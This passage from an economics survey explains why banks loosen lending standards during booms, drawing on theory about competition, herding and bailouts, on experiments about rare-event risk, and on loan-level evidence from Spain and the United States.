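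Each bank's policy therefore depends on what the others report. While most show good profits, none wants to be the first to tighten, but once several have admitted losses, the rest have a reason to follow. The theory predicts that banks will recognise bad loans and tighten their standards together, and later than their borrowers' condition justifies. Rajan supported it with evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

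The manager in this model knows that the loan is bad, so a better risk estimate would not change the decision. Making the losses visible would help, for instance by having outside inspectors value the loans. Rajan's argument concerns loans that are already failing, but it applies at least as strongly to a disaster that hasn't happened. A manager who reserves 0.8 a year against a property crash reports much lower profits than rivals and has no bad borrower to point to as the reason.

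Gorton and He also explain credit cycles by how banks monitor one another. In their theory, each bank uses its performance relative to rivals to form beliefs about how they are behaving, and these beliefs influence how much it lends.

### When checking borrowers stops paying

A borrower rejected by one bank will usually apply to another, which may be unable to tell them from a new borrower. Rejected borrowers are worse than average, so every bank faces adverse selection. This ordinarily makes competing banks more careful, because the bank with the loosest standards ends up with the borrowers that the others rejected.

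Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, explain how that discipline can weaken. They assume that each bank has private information about the borrowers it has dealt with. New borrowers are unknown to all banks, so when many arrive at once, an applicant a bank doesn't recognise is much less likely to have been rejected by another bank.

Suppose a thorough check costs 1 for every 100 an applicant asks to borrow, and a loan of 100 to a bad borrower loses 40. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 2.5 per cent of applicants are bad. In a quiet year, 50 previously rejected borrowers, all of them bad, apply alongside 1,000 new ones, of whom 1 per cent are bad. That makes 60 bad applicants out of 1,050, or 5.7 per cent, so checking avoids losses of about 2.3 per applicant, which is more than its cost of 1.

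Now suppose a boom brings 5,000 new borrowers of the same quality. They join the 50 bad borrowers whom other banks have already turned down, so 100 of the 5,050 applicants, or 2 per cent, are bad, and checking saves only 0.8. A bank that keeps checking has higher costs than its rivals and loses good customers to them. When all the banks stop checking, all 100 bad borrowers get loans, including the 50 turned down earlier.

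Every lender in this example knows that 2 per cent of applicants are bad and prices its loans accordingly. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that looser standards leave banks with worse loans and lower profits, and make a financial crisis more likely. But they also find that total credit expands and that the overall gains from lending may be larger, because more good borrowers get loans. A fall in standards is therefore not necessarily a failure. They offer the model as an explanation for the sequence of financial liberalisation, lending boom and banking crisis in many emerging markets.

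Unlike disaster myopia, this model predicts that standards fall when many new borrowers enter the market, even if the last crash was only two years ago, and hold up through a long calm that brings few new borrowers. The entry of new lenders can matter too. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) report in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* that American mortgage lenders cut their standards when new competitors arrived.

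### How one bank's standards affect another's

Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, follow rejected borrowers over time. In their model, many competing banks face applicants who look identical on public information such as credit scores. A bank can pay for a private check, perhaps by verifying income or appraising collateral. Rejected borrowers return to the pool and may apply again, and no bank can see who has been turned down before.

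With the same figures as before, checking pays if more than 2.5 per cent of the pool is bad. Assume that 1 per cent of new arrivals are bad and that a borrower who never gets a loan applies ten times on average before giving up. If no bank checks, everybody gets a loan at the first attempt, so the pool contains only new arrivals and 1 per cent of it is bad. Checking would save 0.4 per applicant and cost 1, so no bank has a reason to start.

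If every bank checks applicants perfectly, good borrowers get their loans and leave the pool, while bad ones are rejected and keep applying. The share of bad borrowers in the pool then rises to 10 per cent. At that point, checking saves 4 per applicant and still costs 1, so no bank has a reason to stop.

Either situation can last indefinitely in the same economy. A recession that temporarily raises the bad share from 1 to, say, 4 per cent makes checking worthwhile, and the checking then drives the share up to 10 per cent, so standards stay tight after the recession ends. Fishman and colleagues see this as one reason American banks were so slow to relax their standards after the 2008–09 crisis. Good borrowers pay more interest as a result, because the extra interest a bank needs to break even rises from about 0.4 to 1.1 per 100 lent, even though no bad borrower now gets a loan.

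In the basic model, strict lending harms other banks. A bank that rejects a bad borrower protects itself but leaves its competitors with a worse pool of applicants. The lax outcome is better for the economy as a whole, and a government may do well to offer temporary loan guarantees after a shock, before the pool has deteriorated too far.

This result depends partly on where bad borrowers come from. Fishman and colleagues also consider a version in which looser standards attract worse borrowers into the market. Lax lending then has a cost that the individual bank doesn't bear, so standards can be too loose as well as too tight, and the best policy may include a minimum standard.

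What happens to borrowers after a rejection matters just as much. Fishman and colleagues point out that a model by Farboodi and Kondor (2020) assumes rejected borrowers go bankrupt and leave. Strict lending then improves the pool of applicants, which makes checking them less worthwhile, so banks relax their standards and the pool worsens again. Standards therefore rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Choosing between the two models for a particular market requires knowing how long rejected borrowers keep applying there.

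### Making bad loans on purpose

Banks may also lend to borrowers whom they have checked and know to be bad. In *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms*, Petriconi argues that they do this to stop rivals from free-riding on their checks. An approved borrower can show the bank's written offer to a second bank, which learns that the first bank approved the borrower without having to do its own check. The second bank can then make a slightly better offer.

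Suppose a local bank has 100 applicants, of whom 95 are good, and each wants to borrow 100. An outside bank can't check them and spends 0.5 more to manage each loan, so the local bank can charge up to 0.5 above its own costs without losing the customer. If it approves only the 95 good applicants, it earns 47.5.

If the local bank also approves the 5 bad borrowers, it loses 40 on each, or 200 in total. But an outside bank that won these customers would lose the 200 as well, so it would have to charge more. The local bank can therefore raise its interest rates by the same amount, so that the good borrowers cover the 200 loss and the bank earns 0.5 on each of 100 loans, or 50.

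Petriconi predicts that banks make their worst loans at the peak of a boom. They also spend less on checking borrowers, because rivals take part of the benefit. More competition makes both problems worse, even among banks with plenty of equity. The argument depends on rivals being able to see loan offers. Petriconi says that rivals can't see them in most earlier models, and that competition in those models doesn't produce more lending than is good for society.

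Scarce collateral, like competition, can lead banks to make loans they know are bad. *Collateral Scarcity and Bad Credit Booms* (Martinez, Ozturk and colleagues) considers a boom in which the demand for investment grows faster than the value of borrowers' collateral. Banks can then no longer use collateral to separate good borrowers from bad. Their best response is to relax their standards and fund some losing projects, because refusing those would also mean refusing good ones.

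These models explain why standards fall even when banks hold no mistaken beliefs, but the losses in them come from ordinary bad borrowers. They don't explain why banks would stop charging for a rare shock that ruins many of them together. They do suggest that such a shock would do more damage after a boom, because banks would have thinner profits and know less about their borrowers.

### Failing together

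A bank's losses from a rare shock may depend on how many other banks the shock hits. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, argue that when one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, and the government can let its owners lose everything. When most banks fail at once, too few healthy banks are left to buy them, and the government finds it cheaper to rescue some than to close them all. The government would like to promise in advance not to rescue any, but bankers know it would break the promise.

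This gives a bank a reason to choose the same risks as its rivals. Suppose a joint rescue would leave the example bank's owners with half of their 8 of equity. If the bank takes the same risk as the rest of the industry, the shock costs its owners 4, and they need a premium of 0.16. If it takes an equally large risk that no other bank shares, they lose all 8 and need 0.32. The bank can therefore offer cheaper loans in markets that other banks are already crowding into.

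A healthy bank that survives when its rivals fail can also buy them at low prices. If that would be worth 10 to the example bank, a 4 per cent yearly chance of it is worth 0.4 a year. A rescue reduces this reward because the rescued banks are no longer for sale at low prices. Expected rescues therefore reduce both the expected loss from imprudence and the expected profit from prudence. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd. A very large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone.

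Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show that banks can gain from taking the same risks even if none expects to be rescued individually. A central bank can help troubled banks by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper for them to renew their short-term debts. But low rates also harm the rest of the economy, so a cut is worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble. A bank that relies heavily on short-term debt is therefore safer when all the others do too, because it can count on help. A bank that keeps to safer funding then gives up profit for protection it doesn't need.

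There may be two stable outcomes, one in which all the banks are cautious and expect no rescue, and another in which they are all exposed and expect one. Banks could move from the first to the second without changing their view of the odds. This explanation is weaker if the government protects depositors but wipes out shareholders, because the owners of the example bank then lose their 8 whether it fails alone or with others, and they gain much less from failing together. They may still benefit from cheap funding if creditors expect to be rescued. The theory also explains little about lenders that no government would rescue.

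Bankers who herd because they expect a rescue should behave differently from bankers with disaster myopia. They should care how closely their exposures match those of other banks. Myopic bankers may end up with matching exposures too, but they have no reason to seek them, and they should be just as willing to take large risks that nobody else shares.

### Whether competition makes banks less safe

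When a bank fails, its owners lose its franchise value as well as their equity. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that this value had kept protected banks careful and that competition was eroding it. Petriconi calls the argument particularly influential.

Suppose rules against new entrants let a bank earn 1 a year more than its owners could make elsewhere. If the owners discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and the bank has a 4 per cent yearly chance of failing, those extra profits are worth about 7 today. The shock would then cost the owners 15 instead of 8, and they would want a premium of 0.6. If competition removes the extra profit, they again need only 0.32, although their estimate of the odds hasn't changed.

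Protecting banks from competition is an expensive way to make them careful. The owners would charge the full 0.8 only if their franchise were worth 12, which requires extra profits of about 1.7 a year. Borrowers and depositors would have to pay for these profits, which are more than twice the average cost of the shock.

Supervisors could instead require more equity. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Requirements*, warn that this puts more of the owners' money at risk but also reduces the bank's franchise value. If the protected bank has to raise its equity from 8 to 12, its owners have 4 more to lose. But if equity costs the bank 10 per cent a year and deposits cost 3, its yearly profit falls by 0.28 and its franchise value by 2, so the owners' total stake rises by only 2. They recommend combining equity requirements with a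 ceiling on deposit rates, so that banks can't compete away their profits by bidding for deposits.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, objected that these arguments assume the bank chooses how much risk to take. Often the borrower chooses, and a borrower who pays more interest has less to lose by taking risks.

Suppose a firm borrows 100 for a year and can choose either a safe project that returns 120 for certain or a gamble that returns 132 half of the time and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the firm keeps 14 from the safe project and an average of 13 from the gamble, so it chooses the safe project. At 10 per cent, it keeps 10 from the safe project and an average of 11 from the gamble, so it gambles, and the bank faces a 50 per cent chance of losing its money. If competition brings the rate down from 10 to 6 per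 cent, the loan becomes safer.

A bank that dealt only with this firm would never charge 10 per cent, because it would foresee that the firm would then gamble. But a bank with thousands of different borrowers and little competition may find it profitable to raise its rates even though some borrowers will start to gamble. When competition lowers rates, the bank earns less interest from the borrowers who repay, which leaves it with less income to cover its losses. So even if competition makes each borrower safer, the bank may be more likely to fail.

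Which argument matters more depends partly on the kind of loss. Cheaper loans discourage borrowers from choosing risky projects, but they protect banks much less against a property crash that hits careful borrowers too. Keeley's argument seems stronger for that kind of shock.

The effect of competition also depends on how banks compete. Boyd and De Nicolò's argument relies on competition lowering interest rates, but a bank can also win customers by asking for less proof of income or by lending more against the same income. A firm that borrows more has to repay more, just as it would at a higher interest rate, and may again do better by gambling.

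## Experiments on rare events, incentives and risk judgement

People behave differently when they have to learn the odds for themselves than when someone tells them the odds, which may be why disaster myopia seems to contradict one of the best-known findings about risk. That finding comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and which rests on experiments in which researchers told people the odds. The theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight when they choose, which is why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Bankers who did this would charge too much for the risk of a crash, even late in a long calm.

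### Reading the odds and learning them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random. They could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted, in which each point was worth 2 cents.

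One of the problems resembles a bank's decision about the disaster premium. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble had a slightly larger expected loss, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by clicking. The table shows all four problems in which one option was certain.

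| Gamble | Certain alternative | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, the students who clicked gave less weight to the rarer result of the gamble, whether it was good or bad. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

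Experience can also override odds that people have read. In similar experiments, people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and see the result each time. They at first prefer the certain loss but come to favour the gamble in fewer than five rounds. A memorandum that puts the chance of a crash at 4 per cent may therefore lose its influence after a few profitable years, even if nobody disputes the figure.

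### What a small sample leaves out

The students made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven for each button. An event with a probability of 10 per cent has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven draws. Even in a longer sample, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, they should see a 10 per cent event twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more often. In the experiment, 78 per cent of participants saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied.

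A 25-year banking career is also a small sample, since the example bank has a better than one-in-three chance of not experiencing the shock in that time. In the laboratory, each person draws a separate sample, so a group could correct most of its members' errors by pooling their observations. Bankers in the same country all live through the same 25 years, so if the shock doesn't occur, pooling their experience won't correct their errors.

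Small samples had a strong effect on choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an argument by Fox and Hadar that sampling error accounts for the discrepancy. If that is right, the discrepancy arises because people have seen too few rare events, not because experience changes how they treat them.

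Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, tested this on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between the two ways of learning averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer. Where participants decided when to stop drawing, at least one possible outcome failed to appear in 36 per cent of trials.

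Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one. The gap remained in the 3,681 trials where the frequency a participant saw was within a tenth of the true one. Other researchers who had tried to reduce or remove the sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. These results vary too much to show exactly how much of the gap small samples explain.

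The participants mostly responded sensibly to what they had seen. When an outcome had never appeared, they chose the option with the better average so far about 89 per cent of the time. But they made too little allowance for what a short sample might have missed. A bank makes the same mistake if it estimates the danger of property lending from its own twenty good years.

The evidence for fading memory, which is central to disaster myopia, is weaker. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, against 59 per cent for the first half. But of the 21 studies counted by Wulff and colleagues, ten found that recent draws mattered more, nine found no difference, and two found that early draws mattered more. The effect depended on whether participants could decide when to stop. Someone who stops as soon as the latest draws favour one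 option will usually choose that option, so recent draws can predict the choice even if they remember every draw equally well. Bankers can't decide when the next year's results arrive, so they are more like the participants for whom the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

Competition can shrink the sample further. Wulff and colleagues list an experiment by Phillips and others in which people typically took 18 draws without a competitor and one with a competitor. An event with a 10 per cent probability has an 85 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 18 draws. The experiment didn't involve lending, but it suggests that competition could lower lenders' risk estimates as well as put lenders with accurate estimates at a disadvantage. The two explanations for falling standards would then partly overlap.

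### What people say when asked

These experiments measure choices, and a person who knows the odds of a loss may still choose as if it were very unlikely. Researchers can also ask people directly how likely they think a disaster is.

The economists Camille Cornand, Brice Corgnet and Pauline Gandré ran an experiment in France in 2023 and 2024 with 346 finance experts and 590 members of the public, described in emlyon business school's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions* (2025). They defined a disaster as a deep and lasting fall in national output of more than 10 per cent. In data from 42 countries between 1870 and 2021, the chance of one starting was 3 per cent a year. On average, the experts guessed 15 per cent and the public 21.8 per cent. Participants then divided money between a safe asset and a risky one that lost value in a disaster,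 and those who overestimated the danger put too little into the risky asset.

The survey is weak evidence against disaster myopia, even though respondents thought disasters were five to seven times more common than they are. It took place soon after the pandemic, when disaster myopia predicts exaggerated fear, and people asked to estimate a small percentage tend to give answers too close to the middle of the scale. Repeating the survey after twenty quiet years would be a much better test of whether estimates fall with time.

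In the same experiment, when the researchers told participants that 3 disasters had occurred in 100 observations, both groups lowered their estimates and invested more in the risky asset. Saying 30 in 1,000 instead made no significant difference. However, members of the public lowered their estimates by less if they also read short descriptions of the Greek debt crisis and of the pandemic in Britain and Spain. This fits the availability heuristic, since the vivid examples influenced people who had just read the correct frequency. The experts did not react this way.

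### Paying loan officers for volume

None of this shows whether pay can change a lender's estimate of risk. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tests this most directly, in an experiment with just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks. The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience.

The officers reviewed real applications for unsecured small-business loans, mostly between $3,000 and $10,000, which a large Indian lender had already processed. They saw what the lender had known at the time, but not what happened afterwards. Each session contained six files in random order: four loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one loan that had gone bad, and one application that the lender had turned down. Cole and colleagues randomly assigned each officer to one of three main pay schemes for the session.

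| Pay scheme (rupees per file) | Approved, performs | Approved, defaults | Declined | Approving pays if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Penalty for bad loans | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | Any level |

The last column follows from the payments. Under the penalty scheme, for example, an officer gains on average from approving a loan only if 50 times the chance of repayment exceeds 100 times the chance of default. Since four of the six files were good, an officer who approved at random would have broken even on average.

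The officers also scored each applicant from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Cole and colleagues told them that the scores didn't affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would never review them. The experiment therefore recorded each officer's risk estimate separately from the decision to lend, which ordinary bank records rarely do.

How loan officers were paid changed their decisions. The volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, from a little over 70 per cent under the baseline scheme. Under the penalty scheme, officers read more of each file, and the lender's profit per approved loan was $149 to $176 higher. Even with the volume bonus, officers turned down about one application in six, giving up 20 rupees each time. Cole and colleagues think the officers did so out of concern for their careers or reputations.

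Cole and colleagues also conclude that the volume bonus made officers rate the same loans as less risky, but the evidence for this is much weaker. When they adjusted for officers' age, rank and similar characteristics, scores were 0.145 standard deviations (about 2.3 points out of 100) higher under the volume bonus than under the baseline, a difference significant only at the loose 10 per cent level. When they instead removed all fixed differences between individual officers and between individual files, the effect fell to 0.006 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. The second estimate is more precise, and its margin of error allows an increase of at most about 1.3 points. The rise in approvals was almost the same under both methods.

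If the scores did rise, officers on the volume bonus may have read less carefully and found fewer faults, although they didn't read significantly fewer sections. They may also have given good scores to loans they intended to approve, in case somebody later asked why they approved them. Or they may have persuaded themselves that the loans were safe because they didn't want to think they were approving bad ones. Cole and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. An officer who raises a score to protect a reputation hasn't changed any belief about the loan, so even a clear rise in scores would not have proved that pay distorts judgement.

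The evidence is stronger that officers approved more loans while rating them about as risky as before. They became more willing to accept risk, as the explanation based on competition and pay predicts. Inflated scores would still matter if they occurred in real banks, because a bank's records would make its loans look safer just as it began making worse ones.

Cole and colleagues also tried paying some officers three months late. When officers had to pay to read most of a file, the penalty scheme had led them to buy more information, but the delay removed nearly all of this effect. This is discouraging for proposals to make bankers careful by tying bonuses to distant results. But the delay seemed to reduce some of the harm done by the volume bonus, since approved loans were somewhat more profitable when the bonus came late.

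The experiment concerned ordinary defaults. In each session, one in five of the loans that the lender had actually made had defaulted, and more than 90 per cent of such defaults came within five months. Officers judging the chance of a national property crash would have far less evidence, so their pay might influence their estimates more.

### Fear after a bust

A lender's risk tolerance may also change without any change in pay. In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) used what they presented as a survey of investment behaviour in Switzerland to prime financial professionals to think of either a boom or a bust, then measured their attitude to risk. Those primed with the bust were substantially more fearful and more averse to risk than those primed with the boom.

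This suggests a third possible explanation for lending cycles. Suppose the example bank's managers always put the chance of the shock at 4 per cent, but fear makes them demand a premium of 1.6 just after a crash. As the fear fades, they accept 0.8 and then 0.4. This would look just like disaster myopia to an outsider, although the managers' estimate never changed and no rival forced them to cut the premium.

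König-Kersting and Trautmann (2018), in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, ran a similar test on students and did not find the same result. Neither scenario affected the students' investments or produced a systematic emotional reaction. A crash may mean more to people who work in finance, or the original result may have been a fluke, and a test on students can't settle which. For now, the explanation based on the original result deserves less confidence than the effect of pay on approvals.

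Fear might also affect estimates. Wulff and colleagues list two experiments by Frey and others in which fearful participants typically took 45 draws before choosing, while happy participants took 28 in one experiment and 6 in the other. If bankers behave similarly, they will search most for rare dangers just after a crash and least during a boom.

### From the laboratory to a bank

The largest loss in the Technion experiment was worth 64 cents, and the Indian officers' average payment was about one and a half times their hourly wage. Larger stakes do make people more careful. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues describe, participants drew 33 times instead of 11 when the rewards were ten times higher, but a gap of 13 percentage points remained. A bank has far more at stake than any of these people, but it can't choose to observe more crashes.

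The buttons also had fixed odds, so more clicks would generally have improved a participant's estimate, whereas in banking old evidence loses value as the economy changes. Olschewski (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, suggests that researchers simplified these experiments because they mainly wanted to compare learning from experience with reading a description. The simplification helps show how the two differ, but it leaves out much of what makes the risk of a financial disaster hard to estimate.

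The experiments also covered only short periods. Participants in the clicking experiments finished within a session, and the longest delay in the Indian experiment was three months. The effect of that delay suggests that a loss expected in 25 years would influence a loan officer very little, but no experiment has tested this.

A bank might avoid some of the errors that a single participant makes, because it can keep records for longer than any career, hire people who remember the last crash and give its lending committee written odds. But none of these experiments made a careful lender lose customers to a careless one, so they can't show how much competition would weaken such protections. Banks also choose whom to promote. If they favour the officers with the best recent profits, then during a calm they will tend to promote those who took the most exposure to the shock, and the bank's standards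 can fall even if no officer changes their mind.

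## Loan records, bank histories and market prices

Real banks, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, can lose customers to careless rivals. Their records show which loans they approved, on what terms, and which borrowers failed to repay, but not how likely bankers thought a crash was. The records are therefore better evidence of whether lending standards fall in booms, and whether rivals push them down, than of what lenders believed.

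### Lending in Spain's good times

Banks in Spain have to report every loan above €6,000 to a register at the central bank, Banco de España. Jiménez and Saurina (2006) used the register in *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation* to test whether banks make worse loans when they are lending fast.

The first analysis covered whole banks between 1984 and 2002, a period of two lending cycles. On average, 3.94 per cent of a bank's loans were bad. Banks that had grown quickly had more bad loans four years later, but banks that had grown more slowly than their own average did not have fewer. If a bank kept growing one percentage point a year faster, its bad-loan ratio would eventually rise by 0.7 per cent, from 3.94 to about 3.97 per cent of its loans. Economic growth mattered far more, with one extra percentage point cutting the ratio from 3.94 to 2.75 per cent.

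Because of the four-year lag, fast growth makes a bank look safer while it takes on more risk. If a bank with 100 million in loans, of which 4 million are bad, adds 25 million in new loans, its bad-loan ratio immediately falls from 4 to 3.2 per cent, because the new borrowers haven't had time to miss a payment. Jiménez and Saurina suggest that managers and short-term shareholders may want growth because they collect the profits before the losses arrive. But a manager who sincerely trusted the ratio would also pursue growth.

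Jiménez and Saurina then followed individual business loans, checking whether each was in default two, three and four years after the bank made it. Each test covered between 1.4 and 1.8 million loans. Loans that a bank made while growing unusually fast were more likely to be in default three or four years later. They acknowledge that the effect was small. When a bank's growth was one standard deviation above its average, its new loans were 1.9 per cent more likely to default, which would raise defaults from 50 in every 1,000 loans to about 51.

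They also looked at collateral in nearly 2 million loans. An extra percentage point of economic growth made banks 3.1 per cent less likely to ask for it. This could be reasonable, because borrowers are safer in good times. Jiménez and Saurina partly control for borrower risk by including whether each borrower defaulted in the year before or after the loan, but they had no company accounts to show the state of borrowers' finances. They also had no data on interest rates, so they couldn't tell whether banks charged more for loans without collateral.

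The higher default rate has another possible explanation. A bank that grows fast has to lend to more strangers, including some whom other banks have turned down, so it may get worse borrowers even if it applies the same checks as before.

The loan data end in 2004, before the crash that ended Spain's largest property boom. The small effects therefore come from ordinary cycles and provide little evidence about how much damage loose lending does in a severe crisis, which is the kind of loss that disaster myopia concerns.

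### How quickly banks said yes

Economists rarely observe how carefully a bank checks its borrowers. *Screening and Loan Origination Time* (Bedayo, Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) uses the time between a firm's application and the loan as a proxy for that care. The data cover Spain from 2002 to 2015, including the boom and the two crises that followed. The sample includes only firms applying to banks they didn't already borrow from, because a bank may need little time to check an existing customer.

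Banks took about 52 days on average to approve a loan. Bedayo and colleagues measured good times with an index of how much investors expect European share prices to swing, where a low value indicates good times. When the index fell from the top to the bottom of its middle range, banks approved loans 3 per cent faster, or less than two days sooner. The difference was much larger where both the bank and the borrower had little equity. These loans took about 46 days on average in the boom and 60 in the bust, although these averages are not adjusted for other differences between the two periods.

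Bedayo and colleagues found that a loan made in the month of the application was up to 11 per cent more likely to default than one that took three months. The gap roughly halved when they compared loans to the same firm, which suggests that much of it came from differences between the firms that got fast loans and those that got slow ones.

Christmas provides a better test because the firms that borrow then look much like those that borrow at other times. Spanish banks make their quickest lending decisions between 21 December and 7 January, when staff have holidays and parties to go to, and the loans approved faster still defaulted more often. This makes it more likely that haste itself caused some of the defaults. But banks may also be rushing to lend more before the end of the year, and the loans may differ in ways the data don't show.

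How quickly banks approved loans before the crisis also helped to predict which of them got into trouble after 2008. A bank at the 75th percentile of approval speed was 12.4 per cent more likely to end up in distress than one at the 25th. Approval time predicted distress about as well as loan growth, interest rates or collateral did. However, the sample has only a little over 160 banks, and Bedayo and colleagues count some crisis-time mergers as distress, along with state rescues.

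Quick approval may also reflect better technology or a light workload. In a November 2020 draft, Bedayo and colleagues reported that busy branches sped up more than others in good times. In the 2022 version, they found that a branch's workload affects approval time, but no differently in booms than in busts. The main pattern held in both versions, but the change is a reason to be cautious about the more detailed explanations.

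### When the people who remember retire

In *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, Berger and Udell (2003) proposed a explanation related to disaster myopia, that a bank's loan officers gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad borrower. As Jiménez and Saurina summarise it, this happens because officers who lived through the last bust retire and younger ones replace them, while those who stay forget what they learned.

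Through retirement alone, a bank could lose much of its staff's experience of busts, even if no individual forgets anything. If a tenth of its loan officers leave every year, fewer than half of those who saw the last bust will remain after seven years, and only about an eighth after twenty.

Berger and Udell tested the hypothesis on American banks from 1980 to 2000, using data on loan growth, interest rates on individual loans, and managers' survey answers. They measured the time since each bank's last period of heavy losses. This is better than measuring the time since a national recession, because two banks in the same economy can have suffered heavy losses at different times. Their results support the hypothesis.

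Time since a bust is an imperfect measure of memory. A bank that lost heavily eight years ago has also had time to rebuild its equity, replace its managers and clear its bad loans. Any of these could lead it to lend more, even if everybody remembered the losses perfectly. The best evidence would come from comparing banks with the same finances but different numbers of employees who worked through the bust.

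Berger and Udell's hypothesis also differs from disaster myopia because it concerns lenders' skill at judging borrowers rather than their estimate of the chance of disaster. A loan officer may become worse at spotting a weak business but still judge the chance of a property crash accurately, or may check every borrower expertly but ignore the possibility that they will all default together. The American results are evidence that experience matters, but they fit a loss of skill at least as well as a falling estimate of the chance of disaster.

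### Mortgage lenders facing new rivals

Finding lower standards where competition is stronger doesn't prove that competition lowered them. A growing town, for example, attracts new banks and also gives existing ones more reason to lend. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that the ideal test would take otherwise identical markets and make it easier to open banks in some of them, chosen at random. Researchers can't run that experiment, so they have to find something close to it.

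Dell'Ariccia and colleagues compared 379 American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006, using more than 50 million applications from a federal register that covers about 90 per cent of mortgage lending. They looked separately at subprime lenders, which specialise in borrowers with weak or short credit histories. Subprime loans grew from 9 to 20 per cent of new mortgages over the period.

The study's main measure of standards is the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turn down. Subprime lenders denied about half of their applications. The study follows each area over time, accounting for changes in income, unemployment and population. The table applies its estimates to some round-number changes.

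| Change in an area | Change in subprime lenders' denial rate |
|---|---|
| Twice as many mortgage applications | Down 2.1 points |
| 50 per cent more lenders | Down 2.8 points |
| House prices rise 10 points a year faster | Down 3.1 points |
| New entrants' share of subprime applications rises 10 points | Down 1.5 points, at established lenders |
| Share of loans sold within a year rises 10 points | Down 1.2 points in 2000–03 and 2.3 points in 2004–06 |

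Dell'Ariccia and colleagues call the effect of applications substantial because a one-standard-deviation increase in applications lowers the denial rate by 4 percentage points. But that increase means about three and a half times as many applications, which is more like the difference between a large city and a small one than the growth of either. If applications only double, the denial rate falls by about 2 percentage points.

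The figures for entrants are the most direct evidence on competition. They cover lenders already active in an area at the start of the year, so the denial rate didn't fall merely because the newcomers were less strict. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues argue that the newcomers' lower borrowing costs, 2.7 per cent compared with 2.9 per cent, forced local lenders to cut standards. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is a quarter of the example bank's full disaster premium of 0.8 points.

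Past denial rates at established lenders were almost unrelated to later entry, so there is little sign that high denial rates attracted the newcomers by leaving many good borrowers without a loan. A harder problem is that newcomers may have chosen places where they expected borrowers to do well. Established lenders would have had the same information, and might have approved more applications even if nobody had entered.

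The applicants may also have changed. To check this, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used about 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate how features such as income and loan size affected the chance of denial. They used these estimates to predict denial rates in later years, then subtracted the predictions from the actual rates. The remainder also fell as applications and the number of lenders grew. But the predictions don't account for credit scores, one of the first things a mortgage lender looks at, because the register doesn't include them.

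In another check, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used the number and income of new residents to isolate changes in the demand for subprime loans. People who have just moved to an area need homes, but they are unlikely to have chosen it for its lenders' denial rates. Extra demand still lowered the denial rate, which supports the view that growth in applications loosened standards, but the number of competing lenders no longer had a clear effect.

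In the prime market, where borrowers have good credit records, a larger number of lenders had no clear effect on denials, and more applications didn't lower them once the study controlled for changes in the applicants. This fits the theory that competition does most harm when lenders can't tell new borrowers from those rivals have rejected, because public credit records make the two groups easier to tell apart. Forgetfulness about property crashes explains the difference less well, since a crash also threatens prime loans.

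Misjudgement could more easily explain the effect of house prices. Rising prices lowered denial rates about twice as much at subprime lenders as at prime ones. A more valuable house is better collateral, so some loosening was sensible. But lenders may also have approved weak borrowers because they expected prices to keep rising, and we can't tell from denial rates how likely they thought a fall was.

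### A rule about towns of 6,000 people

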